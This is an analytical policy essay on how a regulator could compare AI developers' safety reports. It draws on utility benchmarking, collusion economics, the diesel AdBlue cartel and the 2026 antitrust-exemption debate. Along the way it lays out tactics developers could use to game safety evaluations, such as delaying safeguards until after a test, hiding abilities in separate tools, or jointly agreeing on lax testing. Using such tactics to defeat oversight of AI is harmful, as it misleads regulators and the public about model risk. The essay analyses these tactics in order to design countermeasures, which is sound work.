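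The water industry in England shows the limits of rewards and fines. Its regulator, Ofwat, compares companies to set their cost allowances and some of their performance targets, and companies gain or lose money depending on whether they beat or miss those targets. In November 2026, the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) still found that the industry was struggling with pollution and interruptions to supply. The committee wants better checks on the data companies provide. For serious or repeated failures, it prefers faster and stricter turnaround regimes to ever larger fines. Clifford Chance's *Reforming the UK Water Industry* (2026) reports that the government already plans to replace Ofwat with a regulator that supervises each company according to its own risks. The industry's troubles are a good reason not to expect too much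 from comparison, though they have many causes and don't prove that it failed.

### Relative and absolute standards

The conditions for release should be absolute, because a developer can compare well with its peers while all their models are dangerous. Penalties based on rank can also be too harsh. If no model on the market could help a novice make a weapon, the developer of the worst one might not deserve a fine.

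Relative standards are more useful when nobody knows what a competent developer can achieve. For example, a regulator may not know how long it should take to repair a serious flaw in a model's safeguards. If four developers take about a week and the fifth takes three months, the regulator can reasonably ask the fifth why. A relative standard also rises as the industry improves, whereas a fixed limit of three months might look far too generous in two years.

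But a relative standard can fall too, particularly if the developers slow down together. The regulator can limit how far it falls by setting an absolute minimum and using the comparison only to ask for more than that minimum.

### When candour looks like danger

All four consequences can do harm if the regulator compares the wrong thing. Suppose two firms' models each have 20 flaws that let users get past the safeguards. Firm A searches hard, finds 16 and reports them all. Firm B finds four and reports those. A regulator that counted reported flaws would think Firm A's model was four times as bad, and Firm A would learn to search less next time.

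The regulator can avoid this by scoring coverage, the share of independently discovered flaws that the firm had already reported. Suppose a laboratory tests both models and finds a random 10 of the 20 flaws in each. Firm A reported four-fifths of its model's flaws, so on average its list will include 8 of the laboratory's 10, for a score of about 80%. Firm B reported one-fifth, so its list will include about 2, for a score of about 20%.

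Luck can't reverse this result. Firm A missed only four flaws, so at least six of the laboratory's ten must be on its list, while Firm B can't match more than four. Luck matters more when firms are closer in thoroughness. If one firm had reported 12 of its 20 flaws and another 8, the less thorough firm would tie or win about 17% of the time.

The regulator can also use coverage to estimate how many flaws a model has in total. If Firm A's list of 16 flaws contains 80% of those the laboratory found, it probably contains about 80% of all the model's flaws, so the total is about 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20. Firm B's list has 4 flaws and 20% coverage, which also gives a total of about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some fish and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. The regulator now knows that the two models have about the same number of flaws,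 which it could not have learned from the reports alone.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory's findings are independent of the firm's and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, a laboratory and a firm that use similar methods will tend to find the same easy flaws. Suppose 10 of the 20 flaws are easy, and the laboratory finds exactly those. Firm B's four are all easy too, so its estimated coverage is 40%, twice the true 20%, and the estimated total for its model is only 10. Firm A found all the easy flaws and six hard ones, so its estimated coverage is 100% and the estimated total for its model is 16. Firm A still ranks higher, but both firms look more thorough than they were and both models look safer than they are. Using a laboratory whose methods differ from the firms' would reduce this error.

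Comparing the firms' scores also assumes that the flaws are of similar severity. A firm could report 16 trivial flaws, leave out the four serious ones and still score about 80%. The laboratory should grade each flaw it finds by severity, so that the regulator can calculate coverage separately for the serious flaws. Those scores will be noisier because they depend on fewer flaws.

Firms could also try to match the laboratory's findings without doing the work, for example by writing that a model "sometimes gives harmful answers" and claiming credit for everything the laboratory found. The regulator should accept only entries that someone else could reproduce. It should also collect the firm's list before the laboratory starts, and the laboratory shouldn't see the list until it has finished.

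High coverage shows that a developer searched well and reported honestly, but not that its model is safe. A developer whose model had 500 flaws would score 100% if it listed them all. The regulator could reward high coverage with fewer retests, or with lighter penalties for the flaws a developer disclosed. It should still use the estimated number and severity of the model's flaws to decide whether the model can be sold.

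### How utilities gamed their comparisons

Firms can manipulate even a well-chosen measure. Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004), in *Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking*, define gaming as behaviour that raises profits without making a firm more efficient. Such gaming is often legal, and regulators usually have to infer the motive from the results. All eight electricity regulators in their survey had seen possible gaming of costs and of the comparison method, and two had seen possible gaming involving mergers.

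Jamasb and colleagues used data on 28 utilities in the north-eastern United States to simulate three strategies, without claiming that the utilities had actually used them. Their imaginary regulator gives a score of 100% to the utilities that do the most work for their operating costs and measures the others against them. A utility that scores 60% could supposedly do the same work for 60% of its present cost. The regulator gives it five years to reach that level, but requires cuts of no more than 8% a year to catch up. The regulator also expects every utility to improve by a further 1% a year.

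| What changes | Efficiency score | Operating costs the regulator allows over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 5 raises its costs by 5% before the review | 67.6% to 64.3% | +3.6% |
| Firm 5 raises its costs by 10% before the review | 67.6% to 61.4% | +8.7% |
| Firm 3 raises its costs by 10% before the review | Stays at 100% | +10.0% |
| The regulator fixes the weight of each service | Firm 3 falls from 100% to 87.4% | −7.5% for Firm 3 |
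| Firms 3 and 5 merge | 100% and 67.6% become 91.5% | +10.1% for the two together |

A firm can gain by raising its costs before a review. Its score falls and the regulator demands deeper cuts, but the cuts start from a higher level. An extra $4.7 million of costs in the year of the review lets Firm 5 recover an extra $13.3 million over the next five years. Firm 3 gains even more in percentage terms, since it keeps its perfect score. The two least efficient of the five utilities that Jamasb and colleagues studied closely also keep the whole increase, because the regulator already demands the maximum cuts from them. Jamasb and colleagues cite a study of Chilean utilities whose costs fell early in each price period and rose again before the next review.

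If the regulator rewarded improvement, an AI developer could do something similar by finishing a new safeguard, leaving it switched off until after the first test, and then presenting it as a year's progress. A cap on fines would have the same weakness as the cap on cuts, because a developer already at the maximum would not be fined more for getting worse.

The second strategy is to influence what counts. The simulated regulator gave half the weight to the number of customers and a quarter each to the electricity delivered and the length of the network. This cost Firm 3 $15.9 million, while another top-scoring firm lost nothing. Firms therefore have reason to argue over such details. Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt's 2003 working paper, *Strategic Behaviour under Regulation Benchmarking*, describes disputes over whether to measure a network by the length of its circuits or its routes. A developer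 might press for tests that suit its model, or argue that an attack should count only if it works on the first attempt. Its rivals may want the opposite, which limits how far any one firm can push the regulator.

Merging is the third strategy. Firms 3 and 5 gain a combined $58.5 million without becoming more efficient. Firm 3 had helped set the standard, and after the merger the regulator can no longer compare Firm 5 with it. Firm 1's score also rises, from 57.6% to 67.3%, although Firm 1 has done nothing. A developer might get some of the same benefit without a merger by putting a well-tested flagship model and a barely tested cheaper one in a single report. One utility in the survey, formed by a merger, changed its mind about whether the regulator should count it as three units or one.

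The survey also found utilities moving costs between their regulated and unregulated businesses. A developer could similarly move a dangerous ability into a separate tool that its safety report doesn't cover. Another utility complained that the foreign companies in the comparison were inherently different from it. Developers will make the same complaint about each other, sometimes correctly.

Jamasb and colleagues recommend auditing firms and comparing their costs in review years with their costs in other years. A safety regulator could test models at unannounced times as well as at release. Jamasb and colleagues also suggest combining the results of several methods, so that a firm gains less from manipulating any one of them, and publishing the data so that outsiders can check it.

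### The value of one more comparator

A regulator of AI developers has fewer firms to compare than most utility regulators do, so each firm matters more to the comparison. If the firms' results are independent, going from 17 firms to 16 raises the error in their average by about 3%, while going from five to four raises it by 12%, and from three to two by 22%.

The law on water companies in England and Wales protects the ability of Ofwat, the regulator, to compare them. Households can't choose their water company, so a merger between companies in different regions removes little competition. Oxera's *Water mergers* explains that the main concern is that Ofwat would have one fewer company to compare. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must send a merger of two water companies with turnovers above £10 million for an in-depth investigation unless the merger is unlikely to harm Ofwat's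 comparisons, or the benefits to customers outweigh the harm. The companies can also avoid the investigation by offering a remedy.

In January 2024, Pennon, which supplies about 3.5 million people in south-west England, bought the owner of SES, a smaller company south of London. The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) examines what Ofwat would lose by having 16 comparators instead of 17. Pennon's advisers and Ofwat agreed that the smaller sample would make the cost models up to 5% less precise, which fits the 3% calculated above.

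Ofwat and Pennon disagreed about the standard that companies would have to meet. Ofwat argued that merging Pennon's efficient south-western business with the inefficient SES would average their performance and so lower the level of efficiency among the leaders. Pennon's modelling usually showed the standard getting stricter. Ofwat replied that this was an effect of the formula and that no company had actually improved. With one company fewer, the formula gave more weight to the fourth-best company and less to the fifth.

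The CMA also warned that a merger can make a statistical model look more precise while hiding an important difference between the companies. If two companies work in similar conditions but have very different costs, one may be inefficient, or the model may omit a relevant factor. Once they report as one company, the regulator can't see the difference. Similarly, if Firm A merged with a rival that had reported a much higher success rate on the hacking exercises, averaging their results might hide the discrepancy.

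The CMA found a realistic prospect that the merger would harm Ofwat's comparisons. This is a fairly low threshold, and to speed up the case, Pennon had already accepted that the merger met it. The CMA also expects the harm to grow with each merger, since fewer comparators remain. But in 2015 it allowed Pennon to buy Bournemouth Water without conditions.

Pennon offered to report separately on SES (Morningstar, *UK CMA may clear Pennon acquisition of Sutton & East Surrey*). It had made a similar offer after buying Bristol Water, covering past and forecast costs and what drives them (CMA, *Pennon Bristol Notice of consultation*, 2022). Bristol was still a separate comparator when the CMA examined the SES merger. Separate reporting preserves the figures, but the companies now share an owner, so they are less independent than before.

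When network companies merge, Britain's electricity regulator has fewer firms to compare. According to Jamasb and colleagues, it valued the information lost through a merger at £32 million and deducted this amount from the merged firms' revenue over five years.

A safety regulator could ask for similar powers over mergers between leading developers. For example, it could require the merged company to keep two testing teams and publish two reports for several years. The regulator could also lose a comparator without a merger, if a developer stopped training its own models and began selling a rival's. There would then be no second model to report on, and the regulator would have to rely more on its own laboratory.

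### Foreign firms and a developer's own past

Britain's telephone regulator had no domestic company to compare with BT, so it used local telephone companies in the United States. It spent several years refining the data. Oxera explains that the regulator had to leave out emergency calls, which the two countries treated differently, and remove the cost of BT's data networks because the American figures didn't include them. Pollitt says that regulators find it hard to justify price cuts with foreign comparisons, though some use such comparisons to check how far the companies they regulate are from the best in the world.

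Foreign AI developers are in some ways easier to compare, because a model doesn't depend on local terrain or weather, but the evidence is hard to get. A regulator usually can't inspect a foreign company's records, and the company may report under different rules or not at all. If the company lets anyone download its model, a laboratory can test it without permission. These tests work best for comparing what models can do. Safeguards are harder to compare, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove them. A foreign model that is a year behind is also a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

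A developer's own past reports are easier to obtain, and the company can't easily object that they describe a different business. But Oxera points out in BT's case that a company's history shows only what its performance has been, not what it could be, so a developer that has always run weak tests will look consistent. Past reports are better for noticing sudden changes. If a developer's models completed half of the hacking exercises last year and the new one completes a tenth, despite being better at almost everything else, the regulator should ask what changed.

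## Preventing rivals from settling on lax reports

If all the developers understate the risk by about the same amount, comparing their reports won't reveal the understatement, and a scheme that rewards developers for matching their peers will reward them all.

### How reports become lax together

Developers might agree to keep their reports lax. For example, engineers from five companies could meet to discuss test methods and decide that none of them will give a model more than one attempt at each hacking exercise. They might also agree not to challenge one another's reports. Such an agreement is risky for them because it leaves emails and minutes, and any of the five companies could reveal it.

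In tacit collusion, firms sustain jointly profitable conduct without an explicit agreement. Firm A might publish a report based on single attempts, which the regulator accepts. Firm B, which used to allow ten attempts, notices and cuts its own number to one. Both firms understand that if either allowed ten, the regulator would soon expect ten from everybody, so they can both stay at one without communicating.

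Reports can also become lax without anyone intending it. The EU's Code of Practice sets a minimum of five samples from each relevant test, and developers may all stop at five. If most developers hire the same quick and undemanding evaluator, their reports will agree because they share its errors. A developer that benefits from the evaluator's leniency has little reason to complain.

Competition authorities can punish firms for making an agreement, but they have much more trouble with firms that watch and imitate one another without agreeing to anything. The regulator has to fix a bad template itself, because competition authorities can't do anything about it.

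### Removing the unwanted outcome

The payments described earlier punish a developer for reporting low risk when its peer reports high risk. Under these payments, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing only its own behaviour. But it is also an equilibrium for both to report low risk whatever they find. If they do, each collects the reward of 1 every time, whereas honest developers only break even on average, so the developers prefer the outcome the regulator least wants.

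Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988) showed in *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"* that a regulator can remove such an outcome by offering a firm an extra option that is worth taking only if the other firm is lying. In a simplified version, each developer may bet that its peer will report low risk, winning 1 if the peer does and losing 5 if the peer reports high risk.

As before, the two models are of the same type 80% of the time. Against an honest peer, a developer with a low-risk model expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 from the bet, and one with a high-risk model expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.8, so neither bets. If the peer always reports low risk, the developer wins the bet every time, so when a developer bets, the regulator has a good reason to retest the peer's model.

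The regulator still has to know how similar the models are. If they match 90% of the time, an honest developer with a low-risk model gains 0.4 on average by betting against an honest peer, and the regulator wastes a retest. The two developers could also agree not to bet, which Ma, Moore and Turnbull's firms can't do because they act separately.

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) models firms that can make such agreements, coordinating what they tell the regulator and paying one another to go along. The regulator can design a scheme that makes collusion unprofitable, but it has to give up some efficiency and can no longer get truthful reports without paying for them. However, the firms also keep secrets from each other. A firm bargaining over a joint lie may mislead its partner about its own position, and the regulator can exploit their distrust.

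Tangerås's *Collusion-Proof Yardstick Competition* (2002) studied firms that jointly manipulate their reports without this distrust. The difference matters for developers that want to exchange draft safety reports, because two developers that have seen all of each other's test results can coordinate a false account more easily than two that have to guess each other's results.

In both models, somebody enforces the firms' private deal. No court would enforce a contract to deceive a regulator, so a real deal lasts only while each firm finds it worth keeping.

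### When it pays to keep quiet

Suppose two developers report every round, and each earns 10 a round while both file lax reports. If one reports truthfully instead, it earns 16 that round, perhaps because cautious customers switch to it while the regulator delays its rival. After that, neither trusts the other, so both report truthfully and each earns 4 a round.

Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the future, so that a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that there will be no next round. Write C for the payoff from colluding, D for the payoff from breaking ranks and P for the payoff afterwards. Colluding for ever is worth C ÷ (1 − δ), and breaking ranks is worth D + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Collusion therefore holds if:

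δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (16 − 10) ÷ (16 − 4) = 0.5. If the regulator pays a reward of 4 to the first developer that reports truthfully, D rises to 20 and the threshold to 10 ÷ 16 = 0.625. Raising the threshold further takes increasingly large additions to the reward, which must reach 18 for a threshold of 0.8 and 48 for 0.9.

These thresholds may be too low for AI developers. A company that values a payoff a year away at 90% of its value today, and reports every three months, has a δ of about 0.97 per round. Frequent reports give a regulator fresher information, but they make collusion easier to sustain because rivals can sooner punish a company that stops colluding. However, a developer that expects to pull far ahead with its next model may care little about what its rivals do in two years.

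The payoff of 16 for breaking ranks is also generous. Under Shleifer's price formula, a water company profits immediately if it cuts its costs while its peers stay inefficient, but a developer that admits its model is dangerous while its rivals say theirs are safe may just lose sales. If breaking ranks earned it only 8, it would never do so, however impatient it was. Developers would then file lax reports even without colluding, and the regulator would have to create a reward for candour.

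*Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) analyses a similar game between two local monopolies. In each round, both firms learn whether conditions allow low costs. If they do, both firms can still claim that costs are high and keep the difference. The regulator knows that the firms face identical conditions, so when their reports differ, it concludes that the firm claiming high costs is lying.

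If the regulator only fines the liar, collusion always holds, because a firm that tells the truth gets nothing for it and loses its share of the gains from all future lies. If the regulator also pays the truthful firm a reward A, and a successful lie is worth G to each firm, collusion holds when δ is at least (A − G) ÷ A. This is the formula above with D = A, C = G and P = 0.

The reward can't be unlimited, because a firm with high costs might claim low costs just to collect it. If a lie is worth 3 and the largest safe reward is 5, the threshold is only 0.4, so fairly impatient firms can still collude. Similarly, a developer might exaggerate its model's risk to win a prize for candour. A safety regulator can reduce this problem by paying only after an independent laboratory confirms the report, which the regulator in Chong and Huet's model can't do.

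Chong and Huet also considered auctioning the right to serve both markets. A firm that stops cooperating with its rival in the auction wins the rival's market too. The auction made no difference when only one or two rounds of regulation followed. With ten rounds, their condition implies that firms with a δ between about 0.5 and 0.92 can't keep sharing the markets, because winning both is too tempting, though more patient firms still can. A long government contract for the developer with the best verified report might work the same way, but it would leave the government dependent on one supplier.

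The regulator can also make it harder for developers to see which of them has started reporting truthfully. If a developer could do so for four rounds before its rivals found out, collusion would require δ⁴ to be at least 0.5, which means a δ of at least about 0.84. The EU's Model Reports go to the AI Office and not to competitors, which makes truthful reporting harder for rivals to detect. But the reward for it has to be something rivals can't see, such as fewer inspections, and outside experts can't check secret reports for mistakes.

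### What happened in the laboratory

Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, tested whether people playing firms would collude. Each player ran a local monopoly and repeatedly chose its costs, knowing that a fixed rule would set prices from all the firms' costs. Higher costs made the manager's job easier, up to a point, but reduced the firm's profit.

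They compared four rules, first in an industry with two firms of unequal size. The table gives their theory's predictions, worked out here for two equal firms. The ideal cost is the one best for society, and the collusive cost is the one that gives managers the most comfort.

| Rule for a firm's price | Costs without collusion | Weight on the future needed to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other firms' costs | Ideal | 0.5 |
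| Simple average of all firms' costs | Halfway between ideal and collusive | 0.5 |
| Average of all firms' costs, weighted by size | Halfway between ideal and collusive | 0.5 |
| Lowest cost of any firm | Anywhere from ideal to collusive | 0 |

The last rule, which economists call the best-practice yardstick, does worst. The most efficient firm gains nothing from becoming more efficient, because its own price falls by the same amount as its costs. Firms can therefore settle on high costs without any of them being tempted to cut its own. In the experiment, this rule did lead to the highest prices.

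Asking every developer to match the best one sets a lax standard if all of them are lax. It also gives each developer a reason not to improve, since improving would raise the standard it has to meet. A safety regulator might still find this rule attractive because it sounds strict.

Unequal sizes make collusion harder under the weighted average. If one of two firms serves 60% of customers, the smaller firm has so little influence on the price that it will collude only if its δ is at least 0.75. Once the larger firm serves two-thirds, the threshold reaches 1 and the simplest form of collusion, with equal costs, breaks down. In a companion experiment, Dijkstra and colleagues found that players colluded less in industries with more varied firms.

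Experiments have produced conflicting results on Shleifer's rule, which bases a firm's price on the other firms' costs. *Collusion under yardstick competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) compared it with a rule based on the average of all firms' costs, using firms of equal size. It found that Shleifer's rule gave players a stronger incentive to collude, which outweighed its stronger incentive to cut costs. Dijkstra and colleagues tested several industry structures and found that players colluded somewhat more easily under Shleifer's rule, but that its incentive to cut costs outweighed this, so consumers paid the lowest prices under that rule.

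A safety regulator can't settle the matter from these results, because the players chose costs rather than reports. Leaving a firm's own figure out of the average may help or harm, depending on how readily the firms collude. The finding about varied firms is more encouraging, because AI developers differ a lot in size, business model and attitude to risk.

Collusion was also simpler in the laboratory than it would be in real life, because each player had only one number to choose. Chong and Huet acknowledge that real firms may have to coordinate their accounts, which makes the collusive strategy harder to identify. A developer today would have to guess how its rivals chose their tools, time limits and scoring rules. A common template with fixed settings would remove much of this guesswork by showing developers what to coordinate on.

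### The car makers and the diesel tanks

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for colluding with Daimler over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. The manufacturers were limiting how far they would go beyond a legal requirement, which is close to what a safety regulator should worry about.

Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies held regular technical meetings, and between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the sizes of the tanks, how far a car should travel between refills and how much AdBlue it would use on average. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had avoided competing to do so.

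A regulator that compared the companies' cars would have found similar tanks and consumption, and would probably have taken the similarity as a sign of what was technically reasonable. Checking the cars against the legal minimum wouldn't have revealed the agreement either, because it concerned what the companies did above that minimum.

Daimler told the Commission about the cartel. EU rules give full immunity from fines to the first company that reveals a cartel and provides enough evidence, so Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen's fine was reduced because it cooperated.

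The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation raised no competition concerns, including work on a standard filler neck for the tanks. AI developers could similarly agree on a file format for test records without agreeing on how thoroughly to test.

The decision came nearly seven years after the conduct ended. A diesel car from 2014 may still have been on the road in 2021, so the delay mattered less than it would for AI. By the time a similar case about safety reports was decided, the developers would have replaced the models several times.

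### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

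The argument for such a clause is reasonable. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm, and OpenAI loses customers to the more careless company. The clause may also discourage rivals from relaxing their safeguards, because they know any advantage will be brief.

But the clause can also hide a careless developer. Suppose five developers' safeguards each stop 80 of 100 attacks, and then one developer lets its figure fall to 60, making it an obvious outlier. If the other four have clauses like OpenAI's and use them fully, they can fall to 61, and the regulator sees five nearly identical scores. Every developer has followed its policy, and four can truthfully say they are stricter than the fifth.

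Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate. The version it adopted in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes some of Anthropic's willingness to delay depend on whether the company has a significant lead over competitors.

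A condition of this kind can also make developers more careful. Lawfare quotes a 2026 Anthropic essay in which the company says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Whether a policy tightens or relaxes safeguards, and whether anybody can check the rivals' conduct, matter more than whether the policy depends on rivals. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival should have to notify the regulator first, so that a laboratory can test whether the rival's model is as capable and poorly protected as the developer believes.

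The EU's Code has a different kind of relative standard, which lets a developer skip some steps, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know the reference model well, so it is usually one of the developer's own. A rival's model could qualify if the developer had access to it and full information about it.

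Requiring a full assessment stops a developer from building a long chain of models, each only slightly worse than the last. The exception for older models is weaker because some of them had little testing. The Code also bars developers from using a reference model if they have reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but a developer that never looked carefully for risks may have no such grounds. The AI Office could close this gap by retesting the reference models that developers rely on most.

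### The dispute over antitrust exemptions

American competition law also limits how closely developers may cooperate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge others by weighing their effects on competition. In 2026, developers and their supporters asked for an exemption for safety work, and critics accused them of wanting permission to collude.

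Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) sets out the case for an antitrust exemption. A developer that takes extra time to test a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, so all of them may test less than they would like. If several developers wanted to give the government more than 30 days with their unreleased models, fear of antitrust law would probably stop them from agreeing to do so. Company lawyers are cautious even about letting developers talk to each other. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had not discussed how to counter distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.

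The existing ways to get legal reassurance are slow or incomplete. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. A company can ask for an official opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. New guidance would not prevent private lawsuits. Congress faced the same difficulty with cybersecurity and passed an exemption in 2015, because official guidance from 2014 had left too much doubt. Just Security's contributors are not neutral, since their institute advised on the new exemption bill.

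That bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit a model's release or development. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay or limit, and the department could ask a court to stop them.

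The bill permits agreements "delaying or otherwise limiting" the "testing, or evaluation" of AI, which is alarming for a regulator that compares safety reports. Developers might use this innocently, by agreeing not to run a test that could itself release something dangerous. But the same words could cover an agreement not to test for an ability at all, if the developers could show that they made the agreement to reduce risk.

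The regulator might never learn of such an agreement, because the bill keeps the companies' notices from the public and lets the government use them only to seek an injunction. The regulator could see the same gap in several reports and assume it was normal practice, while the Justice Department held a notice that explained it. Congress could fix this by excluding from the bill any agreements about what developers test or report to regulators, or at least by sending the notices to the regulator too.

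Opponents doubt that an exemption is needed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts about a statutory exemption in November, and most opposed one but thought official guidance would help. One warned of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

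Others distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

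The dispute reached a court in September. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, publicly backed his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying users sued the companies on behalf of other subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

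The users claim that the public statements were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They complain that the companies replaced "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress for rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work, and the lawsuit tests that claim.

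The plaintiffs have to show that an essay and some replies amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult. Even so, the case is likely to make company lawyers more cautious, and it supports Just Security's point that official guidance can't protect a company from private plaintiffs. Caution also limits comparison. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models when they examined each other's work in 2025, possibly because sharing unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention.

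Both sides have a point, but they are often talking about different conduct. A developer that tells its rivals about a new way around safeguards helps them all protect the public, whereas an agreement among rivals on how many attempts to allow in a hacking test can make every report less informative. A narrow exemption, or even good guidance, could protect the exchange of warnings while leaving agreements about testing and reporting fully subject to the law. If developers want a common test, the regulator can set it in public.

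### Floors, retests and leniency

The repeated game gives a rough idea of each remedy's effect. The figures below start from the same payoffs of 10, 16 and 4. A higher threshold means developers have to be more patient to keep colluding.

| Remedy | Weight on the future needed to collude |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Reward of 4 for the first truthful report | 0.625 |
| Surprise retests that expose the lax reports in one round out of five | 0.625 |
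| An absolute floor that cuts the payoff from colluding to 7 | 0.75 |
| The same retests, a fine of 10 and an amnesty for the first to report truthfully | 0.83 |
| The same retests, fine and amnesty, with the reward of 4 | 0.94 |

Retests work by shortening collusion. If each round has a one-in-five chance of ending it, a future round of collusion is worth 0.8 times as much, so the threshold for sustaining collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. The regulator could reach a one-in-five chance by retesting in a quarter of the rounds with a method that detects understatement 80% of the time. Retests must be unannounced, because developers that know the date can all file careful reports for that round.

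An absolute floor, such as a list of required tests with a fixed number of attempts, helps against secret agreements, tacit collusion and bad templates, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anybody colluded. However, the car makers met the legal minimum and went no further. The regulator should set the floor at a level that would be acceptable if no developer exceeded it, then raise it when its own laboratory shows that better testing is practical.

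If an independent laboratory finds that every developer's reported score was far too low, the developers may have colluded or they may have made the same honest mistake. Their internal records can help the regulator tell which happened, as they can for a single firm. If no developer's engineers got a higher score in private, the regulator should change the common test and not punish anyone.

Leniency means reducing or cancelling the penalty for a firm that reveals collusion. Without it, a fine can help collusion last by discouraging firms from revealing it. If a developer that came forward had to pay 10 for its own past reports, it would earn 16 − 10 = 6, less than the 10 it gets by staying quiet. If only the first developer to come forward gets amnesty, each has reason to fear that another will do so first. Daimler saved €727 million through leniency.

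A competition authority can cancel only its own fine. A developer that confessed to an agreement about safety reports would also be admitting that some of those reports were misleading, so it could still face penalties under California's SB 53 and lawsuits from customers. The safety regulator and the competition authority would have to offer the amnesty together, and the law would have to limit what private plaintiffs could claim from the first firm to confess. Even with amnesty, the developer should have to correct its reports and repair its safeguards before it can keep selling the model.

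Leniency does little against tacit collusion, because there is no explicit agreement for a developer to reveal. In those cases the regulator needs to reward candour routinely, for instance by inspecting a developer less often after a retest confirms that its unusually worrying report was accurate. If money is short, floors and surprise retests should come first, because they are useful even if the developers have never colluded, and the regulator can start both without waiting for a confession.

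## Deciding whether to let rivals challenge reports

Surprise retests depend on the regulator's own laboratory, which can examine only a few models at a time. Rival developers also have laboratories, and they have a commercial reason to look for mistakes in one another's reports. Before giving them a formal right to challenge those reports, a regulator should ask how much of the truth two self-interested companies would reveal, and whether they would use the right at all.

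### When opposed interests bring out the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties reveals the truth. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The decision maker learns everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one party gains by revealing it.

Suppose Firm A reported that its model completed one of ten hacking exercises, when it actually completed five. Firms A and B both hold a record of the model's run on each exercise, and the regulator can tell a real record from a fake. Firm A wants the model to look weak, so it submits the five failures. Firm B wants the model to look dangerous, so it submits the five successes. The regulator gets all ten records without needing to know how many exercises there were or guess what either firm was hiding,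 because every record helps one of the firms.

One firm can be enough if the regulator is suspicious and well informed. If the regulator knows there were ten exercises, it can announce that it will count every missing record as a success. Firm A then has to submit all five failures, and the regulator can infer that the other five exercises were successes. But a regulator that thought there were only five exercises would accept the five failures as the full record. A rival is therefore most useful when the regulator doesn't know what is missing, which is often the case when a safety report omits something.

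The result depends on both firms having the evidence. Suppose Firm B can use only the product on sale, whose safeguards block two of the five exercises the model could otherwise complete. The regulator then receives five failures and three successes, and estimates the success rate at 38% instead of 50%. It can correct this only if it knows about the other two exercises and can have someone run them without safeguards.

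The regulator also has to be able to check the records. Otherwise, Firm B can claim nine successes and Firm A can claim one, and the regulator learns little except what each firm wants. Rerunning the exercises helps, but if a model completes an exercise on one attempt in five, Firm B can soon produce a genuine success and Firm A can produce a genuine failure. Neither result shows how often the model succeeds, so each firm should have to hand over records of all its attempts and the settings it used.

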